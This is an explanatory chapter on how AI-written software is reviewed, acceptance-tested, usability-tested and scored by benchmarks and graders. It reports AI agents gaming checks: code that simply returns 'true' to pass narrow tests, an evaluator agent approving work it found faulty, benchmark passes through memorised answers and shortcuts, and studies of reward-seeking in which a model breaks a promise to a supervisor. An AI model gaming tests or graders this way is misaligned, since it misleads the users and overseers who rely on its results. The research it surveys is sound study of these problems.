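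*The End of Code Review* contains no new experiments, and its claim that agents find defects at least as well as people is hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' results. But its doubts about human reviewers have some support. *Merged, Not Measured* found 14 agent changes that each had an unmentioned effect on the software's behaviour. Maintainers had merged all 14, and finding the effects required running the code.

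Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, replies that code review can't be split into separate jobs for an agent to take over one at a time. An experienced engineer's confusion about a change is a useful warning that the code is too complicated or its purpose is unclear. A language model can process code that no person could follow, so it doesn't give this warning. The warning matters less if agents will make every later change, because the team can then tolerate code that confuses people until something goes wrong that the agents can't fix.

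METR's study more directly supports reading code, since a reader can notice a case that nobody tested. The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests, in some cases because the code didn't work or broke something else, and they did so without running the projects' automatic checks.

Software now does most of the code reading for the Claude Code team. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code and reviews most changes before any person sees them, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). A separate program then estimates the risk of each change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code. Anthropic's employees use new features first, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a change that causes trouble.

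Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but it is a company's account of its own product, and there is no comparison with how the same team would have done with more human reading. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes than before. The share undone also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. A small shop has no staff of engineers to try each new version before its customers do.

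Osmani (2026) used to advise people to read every line of AI-written code, but now says in *The Code Nobody Reads* that every change needs some kind of review and a person who owns the decision to release it. Most of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know where to read closely. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should see any change to payments, access rights, database structure or an interface that other programs share.

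Faults in these areas can stay hidden while people use the program. An owner who tries the new checkout will probably see every payment succeed, because the double charge happens only when the payment service's response gets lost. A programmer who reads the retry function can see that it sends no reference number. A test can also find this fault, but only if someone thinks to simulate the lost response.

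## Acceptance testing with clients and end users

After a reviewer has judged the code and merged a change, the client still has to decide whether the finished program is what they wanted. An acceptance test lets them decide this without reading any code.

The people involved at this stage know different things. The *client* pays for the software and accepts or rejects it. *End users* work with it afterwards. The developer, who may now be a coding agent, tests whether it does what the client agreed to. For the shop's refund page, the client is the owner, and the end users are the customers who want their money back and the shop assistant who serves them. The owner knows when the shop gives refunds, but not whether the assistant can find the right button while customers are queuing. Clients and users can also want different things, so an owner might be happy with a refund page that customers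 struggle to find.

### Agreeing on a refund rule

Suppose the owner tells the developer, "Customers can return things within 14 days." The two then agree on *acceptance criteria*, the conditions the software must meet before the owner accepts it. Teams often write these as scenarios in a notation called Gherkin, where "given" describes the starting situation, "when" an action, and "then" a result that anyone can observe.

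| Given | When | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A $12 mug arrived 10 days ago | The customer returns it | The shop refunds $12 |
| A $12 mug arrived 14 days ago | The customer returns it | The shop refunds $12 |
| A $12 mug arrived 15 days ago | The customer returns it | The shop refuses the refund |
| A $12 mug engraved with the customer's name arrived 10 days ago | The customer returns it | ? |

To write the first row, the developer has to ask whether the 14 days run from the order or the delivery. The last row is an exception the owner forgot. The shop can't resell a mug with somebody's name on it, so the owner decides to refuse the refund. That decision raises another case, an engraved mug that arrives broken, which the owner decides to refund. Without the last row, a program that refunds every engraved mug would pass all the tests.

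AI can suggest such cases. In *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (2025), Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues gave employees of a software company in the car industry a tool that turns a short description of a feature into Gherkin scenarios. Employees used it 166 times in two months and rated the result 65 times, 62 of them as useful. One team wrote that the tool had alerted them to an error they hadn't considered, and they added an error screen to the product.

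A second tool turned 50 scenarios for a shopping site into scripts that operate the site in a browser. The researchers could use 30 of the scripts as they were. Four needed a one-line correction, 12 needed information missing from the scenario or the description, and four weren't worth repairing. One test failed because the site hid a button that, according to the scenario, should have been visible but disabled. The researchers counted this as a fault in the site. The tool used GPT-4 Turbo, so current tools should need fewer corrections.

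Forgotten exceptions may remain the weak point. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which every model had trouble covering "negative paths", the cases where the program should refuse or report an error. The way a tool selects its scenarios can make this worse. *Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that draws on summaries of the code as well as the written criteria, then deletes scenarios that don't fit the criteria. This keeps the tests practical, but the filter could delete the engraved mug scenario because the owner never mentioned it. A scenario based on the code may also describe only what the program already does.

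### Testing the tests

A faulty acceptance test may reject good software or accept bad software. Li and colleagues checked the tests in their SWE-Clar benchmark by running each task's tests on three programs.

| Program | Expected result | Fault exposed by the opposite result | Example for the refund page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference program that meets the requirements | Pass | The test contradicts the requirements, or the reference program is faulty | The test expects a refund on day 15 |
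| An equivalent program, written differently | Pass | The test demands something the client never required | The test expects one exact wording of the confirmation message |
| A program that breaks one requirement | Fail | The test misses the violation | The test never tries an engraved mug |

The first two programs test whether the acceptance tests are sound, and the wrong program tests whether they are complete, in the senses used earlier for postconditions. All three gave the expected result on all 100 tasks. Li and colleagues also ran the tests on the unfinished projects that the agents start from. None of the 512 requirements passed, so no agent could get credit for a requirement by doing nothing.

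The completeness check is weak because each task has about five requirements and its wrong program breaks only one. All three runs would also miss a mistake that the tests share with the reference program, such as treating engraved mugs as refundable. GPT-6 Astra and human contributors developed both the tests and the reference program, so it was up to the benchmark's two reviewers to catch such a mistake.

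Because the tests rely on an agreed format, a refund program that makes the right decisions could still fail if it labels the refund "amount" and the test checks for "total". Li and colleagues also left out jobs that were mainly design, because those are hard to judge objectively.

### Agents that accept or reject the work

SWE-Clar keeps its acceptance tests private, because an agent that can see a test can write code just for that test. StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, ran into this problem in 2025 when it set up a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy writes in the company's own report, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), that agents passed narrow tests with code that simply returned "true". A refund program that approves everything would likewise pass the first row of the table above.

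The team therefore wrote scenarios that each follow a user through a whole task, and often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see or change them. An AI model judges the results. The team's measure of success is

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

Measuring the percentage of satisfactory runs suits software whose behaviour varies from run to run, but the percentage doesn't show how serious the failures are. If 990 runs out of 1,000 are satisfactory, the score is 99% whether the other ten show an ugly page or charge a customer twice.

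StrongDM's agents also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. An imitation of the shop's payment service could be made to lose a response, which would reveal the double charge. But such an imitation is domain knowledge, and it can be wrong, like the belief that wheels turn on a wet runway. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked largely from the services' public documentation. If a real service does something its documentation doesn't mention, the software may pass every scenario and still fail with customers.

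Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department, which is expensive but very effective. He also worries about the price. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate. McCarthy's report shows that a company can work this way, but it includes no figures for faults that reached customers, so readers can't judge how well the software turned out. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) adds that existing regulation isn't ready for software that no person has reviewed. People still define the intent, the scenarios and the constraints, according to StrongDM's own description.

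Anthropic published its own account in 2026 of a system in which agents also agree on the acceptance criteria.

1. A *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification.
2. A *generator* proposes what to build next and how to check it. An *evaluator* reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree.
3. The generator writes the code.
4. The evaluator operates the running program in a browser, as a user would, and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below a set minimum, the generator gets the work back with a list of faults.

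An Anthropic engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced one that looked right, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. When three agents did the work, the game was playable, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. The agents had agreed on 27 criteria for just the level editor and some related work. In a later test with a music program, the evaluator agent found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing.

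The evaluator needed a lot of correction before it was useful. At first it would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant, and approve the work. The engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions several times. Even then, the evaluator missed faults that the engineer found by playing the game, including a wall too high to jump over. The program also didn't make clear to new users that they should create characters before building a level. Since Claude can't hear, the evaluator was little help in judging the music.

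These are single runs, judged by the person who designed the system. The user also approved none of the 27 criteria. The planner, instructed to be ambitious, turned a one-sentence request into 16 features, including sound effects and links for sharing games. The evaluator then checked the program against the planner's interpretation of the request. A shop owner could use the same system more safely by reading the criteria before the generator starts work, although 27 for each stage would soon be too many to read.

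### Owners who judge the software themselves

Many people now ask an agent for software and decide alone whether to use it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who program by prompting, divided equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups were similarly aware that AI-written code can be faulty, but the only people who said they never checked the code before using it were non-developers. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 518 first-hand accounts, also found people who skipped testing or left it to the AI, and people who could build a program but not debug it.

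A non-developer can't usefully read the code, so it matters more whether they can judge what it does. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), Virk and Liu gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-English explanations of an AI's analyses. They warned participants that the analyses often contained mistakes and offered a bonus for finding them. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Half the participants noticed the mistake. In a new group that saw the AI's steps set out as a list, eight out of nine noticed it.

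Participants found it harder to notice what was missing. Most overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. The engraved mug is the same kind of omission. Virk and Liu's participants judged someone else's request from a description, without a program to try, so an owner testing their own refund page might do better.

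In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a woman who isn't a programmer got the software she needed. She wrote a specification in Romanian for an app to manage school trips, had Google's AI build it, tested it and had the faults corrected. The AI made significant mistakes along the way. She knew the work the app was for and had already built more than 20 smaller projects on a Google AI course, so an average first-time user may find it harder.

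*AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) was designed to give owners more help. Thirty people, most with little programming experience, each had apps built from their own ideas. In the comparison system, Claude Code wrote the app and a separate agent evaluated it. AppLooper added simulated users, a testing agent that couldn't change the code, and an agent that checked each version only against what the owner had said. For example, the owner of a to-do list wanted a "Today" filter and would accept it only if a task due today was still there after reloading the page. The owner also tries each version, and approval covers only that version, so the owner has to approve the app again if an agent changes anything afterwards.

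In a study by He and colleagues, twenty participants preferred the app from AppLooper, three preferred the other one, and seven rated them about the same. Sixteen trusted the AppLooper app more when deciding whether to release it, and three trusted it less. These ratings measure preference and trust, but people can trust faulty software. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an interface designed to help people check a web agent's work saved them time but did not meaningfully improve their judgments. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong result.

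### Watching people use the software

An owner who has discussed the refund page for weeks already knows where everything is, so the simplest way to find out how a new customer will manage is to watch one use it. In a usability session, a researcher gives someone a task, such as "return the mug you bought last week", without explaining how to do it. The person thinks aloud while the researcher notes whether they finish, how many steps they take and where they hesitate.

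A *cognitive walkthrough* organises these observations around four questions. Will users try to do the right thing? Will they notice that the right action is available? Will they connect it with what they want? After they take it, will they see that they are closer to their goal? If a customer who wants a refund never opens a menu called "Order management", they may have noticed the menu but not connected it with refunds.

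Even a few sessions can reveal a common problem. If each person has an independent chance p of running into it, the chance that at least one of n people does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one customer in five misunderstands the menu, five sessions have a 67% chance of showing this, and ten have an 89% chance.

### Simulated users and people on the same software

Sessions with people take time and money, so researchers have tested whether AI models can replace the participants. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), gave the same tasks in two phone apps to ten people, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people completed 88% of the tasks, and the models completed 100% and 97%. The people who finished took about ten steps on average, and the models took between seven and eight. The sessions with people revealed ten places where a user might go wrong, while all 16 model runs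 together revealed only three.

The models were too good at the tasks to stand in for human test users. When two menus both looked plausible, a model picked the likelier one, while some people tried everything to see what was there. People also misremembered where they had seen a feature, whereas the models had a complete record of earlier screens. The models were more useful when Zhong and colleagues asked them to flag confusing screens as they went. The odds that a person had trouble were 2 to 7.5 times as high on the screens a model flagged as on the others. A developer using these tools should therefore ask where a person might get lost, rather than whether the model finished the task.

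*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) is a larger comparison, based on real company studies that showed people a picture of a page and asked where they would click first. The researchers had GPT-4.1 predict the clicks in 45 such tasks, from 12 studies with 3,431 participants. It predicted the most popular choice in 71% of tasks, but its spread of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53%. On average, people clicked on nine different places per task and the model on about five. The model missed some informative mistakes, such as clicks on a similar label with another meaning. Neither detailed descriptions of the participants nor the newer GPT-5.2 helped much. The researchers work for a company that sells user-research tools, so they have an interest in the result.

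Simulated users can also get the importance of a problem wrong. In *Synthetic TLX* (2026), Kuo, Morris and colleagues had 162 people do one of three kinds of task, such as shopping on a website, and rate how demanding it was. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same tasks and predicted the ratings. The ratings and the predictions were both higher for the harder versions of each task. But people rated the shopping site as more demanding when item names appeared only under the mouse pointer and sizes had unexplained numbers than when they had to buy a set instead of single items and verify an address before signing up. The agents predicted the opposite. A developer who had time to fix only one of these problems and relied on the agents would have chosen the wrong one.

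Training may narrow these differences. Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), added deliberate flaws to copies of websites and collected designers' judgments of which copies were easier to use. Agents trained on this material became better at telling a good version from a flawed one. Such agents are useful for catching known kinds of flaw before real people test the software, so that those people can spend their time on problems the training didn't include.

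### Releasing to a few people first

Some faults are too rare to find reliably in a test session. Suppose the payment service's response gets lost once in every 1,000 payments. By the formula above, an owner who tries 20 payments has a 2% chance of seeing the double charge. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the new version to a small group, as the Claude Code team does with Anthropic's employees, watches for trouble and then widens the group. If the shop takes 30,000 payments a month and sends a tenth of them through the new version, the fault has a 95% chance of occurring in the first month. About three customers would be charged twice, instead of about 30 with a full release.

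If a customer is charged three times for one order, the program records three successful payments. To catch the error, the shop needs to count charges per order each day or rely on customers to check their bank statements. Usage data show what people do but not why. If a third of customers leave the refund page when it asks for an order number, they may have lost the number or changed their minds, and the owner has to ask them.

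Once the software has enough users, the owner can also compare two versions by showing each customer one of them at random. *AgentA/B* (2025) tried this with simulated shoppers, who made 414 purchases with a simplified set of product filters and 404 with the original. The simplified filters also did better in a test with real customers, but the two tests could agree by chance half the time. The study presents simulation as a trial run before tests with real people. The owner must also choose the right measure, because judging a refund page by how few refunds it produces would favor a page that customers can't find.

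Rare events are only one reason why requirements appear late. End users know things the client doesn't, such as what a shop assistant does when a customer has no receipt. Delivered software also changes what people do, as Easterbrook observed. Once a refund takes one click, customers may start ordering three sizes and returning two, and the owner may want a limit that would have seemed pointless before.

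Approval before release can therefore cover only the requirements people know about by then. The owner can approve the refund scenarios, try the page and watch a few customers use it, but should also decide in advance what would make the shop withdraw the new version. Faults whose harm the shop can't undo, such as publishing customers' addresses, need thorough checks before anyone uses the program, because in a staged release they would come to light only after harming the first group. A wrong refund is easier to put right. Suppose that some weeks after the release, a customer returns a mug they were given as a present. The program refunds the friend who paid for it, as every approved scenario allows, and the customer gets nothing. The owner can apologise, offer a voucher and add a row for this case to the table.

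## Tests and human ratings as scores and training rewards

A shop owner can try one refund page and decide whether to keep it, but a company that trains a coding agent has to judge far more programs than people could try. It therefore uses stand-ins for what a user would want, mainly hidden tests, votes by people who compare two programs, and *learned graders*, which are AI models that score programs. A benchmark turns the results into a published score. In *reinforcement learning*, the results become a *reward*, a number that determines which of the model's behaviours training strengthens.

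### From a prompt to a reward

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the benchmark's tasks, from the security scanner Vuls, as an example. At each step, the stand-in can differ from what the user wanted.

1. The project wanted its scanner to list the applications installed on a Mac. A programmer wrote the change and some tests for it. These tests may fit only that programmer's way of doing the job.
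2. The benchmark's makers took a copy of the project from before the change. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts then wrote an instruction from the project's records. They may have left out something that the tests check.
3. The makers ran the tests on the project before and after the change. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark built in much the same way, explains how to sort them. Tests that fail before the change and pass after it check the new feature, and tests that pass both times check that nothing else has broken. Behaviour that nobody tested doesn't count.
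4. An agent received the instruction and the old project, but not the tests. The instruction told it to keep application names exactly as they were, apart from stray spaces. For an application whose name the scanner couldn't read, some agents used the name of its folder, "Sample.app".
5. The hidden test expected "Sample", because the original programmer's code removes the ending. These agents failed the task for following the instruction.

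The score is all or nothing:

score = 1 if the program passes every test in both groups, and 0 if it fails any of them

A benchmark reports the average over its tasks. Training can use the same number as a reward, and researchers have released tens of thousands of tasks of this kind for the purpose. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens or weakens the behaviour in each attempt according to its *advantage*. Apart from a scaling factor, this is

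advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

Suppose a model tries the Vuls task eight times and only one attempt removes the ending. That attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, and the other seven have −0.125 each. Training then makes the model more likely to change names it was told to leave alone. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the task doesn't change the model.

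### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the benchmark used in METR's study of maintainers. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a working program that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs, but the description covers only one. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't review.

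Models sometimes passed faulty tests anyway because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that wasn't clear from the description, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

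OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers objected more often to tests that checked too little. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number may be higher.

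At most 482 tasks were sound by the engineers' count. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easy to pass, while others reject good work. The table gives an invented example of each of the four faults OpenAI found.

| Fault | Invented example | Effect on the score | Effect as a training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The owner asks for a way to refund an order. The test works only if the function is called `issue_refund`. | Too low | Favors guessing the original programmer's choices |
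| Underspecified prompt | The request says "refund returns within 14 days". The tests also require the shop to refuse engraved mugs. | Too low | Favors guessing rules that the agent had no way to know |
| Low-coverage tests | The request includes the rule about engraved mugs, but the tests try only plain ones. | Too high | Gives no credit for following the rule |
| Misleading prompt | The request says that the 14 days run from the order. The tests count them from delivery. | Too low for agents that follow the request | Favors ignoring the request |

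Low coverage is the hardest of these to notice from the results, because no test fails. If no test covers refunds for engraved mugs, and four of eight otherwise correct programs rightly refuse them while four give them, all eight pass. Each then has an advantage of 0, so training can't favor the four correct programs. If the extra code for engraved mugs occasionally breaks something the tests do check, training will favor leaving it out.

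### The corrected benchmark

Dan and colleagues published a corrected version in October 2026, repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing 89. These numbers aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading set-up, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests when only a few counted.

They required each instruction to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original programmer achieved it. They never changed a test to fit an instruction. After each correction to an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a program from the new text. They kept the correction only if that program passed the hidden tests. Once the Vuls instruction said to remove the ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which no agent had done before.

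The engineers didn't write new tests, so they removed 33 of the 34 tasks whose main fault was weak tests. One of these tasks was to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

Of the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of 11 systems, solved 87.2%. These models are newer than those behind OpenAI's 80.3%, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the repairs alone. The original fixes were also public before these models existed, so the models may have memorized some of them. A near-perfect score means only that nearly all the changes passed the tests, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass.

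### Votes between two programs

Tests are better suited to checking a refund rule than the look of a web page. On public sites such as Code Arena, a person types a request, two anonymous models each build a program, and the person tries both and votes for one. On a similar site, *BigCodeArena* (2025), voters can also edit the code before they choose. The sites use the votes to rank models.

A vote has a clear advantage over a hidden test because the voter wrote the request and knows what it meant. But the vote measures only which program that person preferred after a short trial, and a broken program can win if the other one looks worse. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, analyzed 6,858 Code Arena votes and kept only those from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the two websites. A checkout that charges twice for one payment in 1,000 would almost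 never lose a vote over that bug. Factors unrelated to the program can also affect the vote. *BigCodeArena* warns that people may favor the model that answers faster even when its work is worse.

Some votes are careless. For *WebCraftBench* (2026), six more people reviewed and corrected the votes on 197 pairs of web applications, and an automatic score then agreed with the corrected votes on 168 pairs, or 85%. Correcting votes makes them more consistent, but if the original voter really did prefer the other page, the correction replaces that preference with someone else's judgment.

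### Graders trained on votes

Training needs far more judgments than voters can provide, so developers train a grader to predict the votes. The grader gives each program a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two programs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning a person's vote, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the grader to give higher probabilities to the programs people voted for. Its scores can then serve as rewards for programs that no person has seen.

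Chi and colleagues trained such a grader on 20,160 earlier votes. It predicted about 70% of the newer ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code and 69.1% when it could also see a recording of another AI model using each website. Recordings didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna. Even the best grader disagreed with the voter on about three pairs in ten. In some of those pairs the voter probably had little preference, but a model trained with the grader will also learn any preference that the grader has and people don't.

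### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model for human approval, makes the model's mistakes harder to see. They distinguish whether a program is correct from whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and both from the automatic substitute for that person's judgment used in training.

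The researchers had too few human judgments to train a grader for their programming experiment. In a pilot, people had checked programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore gave a small model a reward of 1 when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, and 0 otherwise. Ten students then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it, and earned more for correct judgments.

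The students approved programs written after the training 14.3 percentage points more often, although these were barely more likely to be correct. The share of programs the students misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The later programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed all the students' tests.

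A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the explanation. It reports major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the reviewers corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, but they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

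The students did make the measured errors, but these may reflect faulty training rather than the normal effects of training for approval. The reward was also only a rough imitation of approval. The experiment is better evidence that people can fail to notice when a model has learned to pass easy checks.

### When the model follows the grader

Models sometimes satisfy the tests while ignoring the instruction. This differs from specification satisficing, in which, as Wang and Zhang point out, the agent has no test result or reward to aim for. During the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model passed 351 tasks without working out the solutions itself. When the researchers closed off that route, only 237 of those passes remained. Dan and colleagues cite another team's correction of the same benchmark, which turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

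Such counts don't show what a model does when there is no shortcut to take. If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a model that follows the user will write the same program as one that follows the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the grader.

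They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other version swaps the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

gap = share of programs with double quotes if the grader prefers them − share with double quotes if users prefer them

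A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers used style choices because neither option is better, so a model has no other reason to switch. They also compared the grader's preference with that of OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and with an invented European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early stages to the late ones, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or the law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between them changed little.

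The researchers also tested a more important choice than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other version, these preferences are swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

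| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task done, so that belief didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made the model keep its promise, but believing that the company's leadership wanted honesty did not.

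These were unreleased stages of a model from 2025, and the released o3 may behave differently. The rise was clear on short programming tasks and the promise task, but it was smaller on a set of more realistic programming exercises, where the evidence was mixed.

Results from two other models suggest that rewarding a model for cheating on tests strengthens the tendency. On a choice between two ways of writing a loop, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. Kimi K2.5's rose only from 2 to 15.

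A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the full reward, so more training with the same grader won't teach it to behave differently. Højmark and colleagues argue that the model's behaviour becomes unreliable when the grader is flawed or absent. A shop owner's request usually comes without a grader, and an agent that has learned to look for one may treat any tests it finds in the project as the goal, including tests written before the owner thought of engraved mugs.

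### Remedies and their measured effects

A wrong program is less likely to pass more thorough tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for passing all of a problem's tests instead of the two easiest, it produced more correct programs, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues reported may affect this comparison too.

Having capable agents attempt the tasks helps to find faulty tests. In Dan and colleagues' audit, a review of the instructions, tests and reference solutions flagged 161 tasks. A separate review of agents' failed attempts flagged 54, including 39 that the first review had not flagged. Some faults showed up only when an agent wrote a reasonable program and the tests rejected it. In *Longtail-SWE*, agents attempt each task while the benchmark is being built, judge whether the task itself is faulty, and repair it if it is.

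A grader can also combine evidence from reading the code with evidence from running the program. Chi and colleagues had AI models check whether features worked in computer games where people had complained about particular faults. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 63.0% of the broken features from the code alone and 71.1% when it could also play the game. In another experiment, a model repaired broken features and checked its own work over five rounds. It fixed 55.4% of them when it checked only the code and 75.5% when it also played the game. A stronger AI model decided which repairs had succeeded, so the repair percentages depend partly on how accurately it judged them.

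The same researchers trained a small model to build websites, once with a grader given only the code and once with a grader given only recordings of the site in use. With the recording grader, 11.5% of the websites failed to build, compared with 18.7% with the code grader, and the model wrote 35.7% less code. Each trained model also scored higher than the other on the grader used to train it, as expected if models learn what a particular grader rewards. Developers therefore need to evaluate a model with a grader that wasn't used to train it. Chi and colleagues used an automatic judge, which ranked the sites from the model trained with recordings above those from the original model, but they didn't ask people to vote on the sites.

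Better tests and graders can't reveal a requirement that the user never stated, but training can reward the model for asking the user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used such rewards to train CLARITI, which matched GPT-5's repair rate while asking 41% fewer questions.
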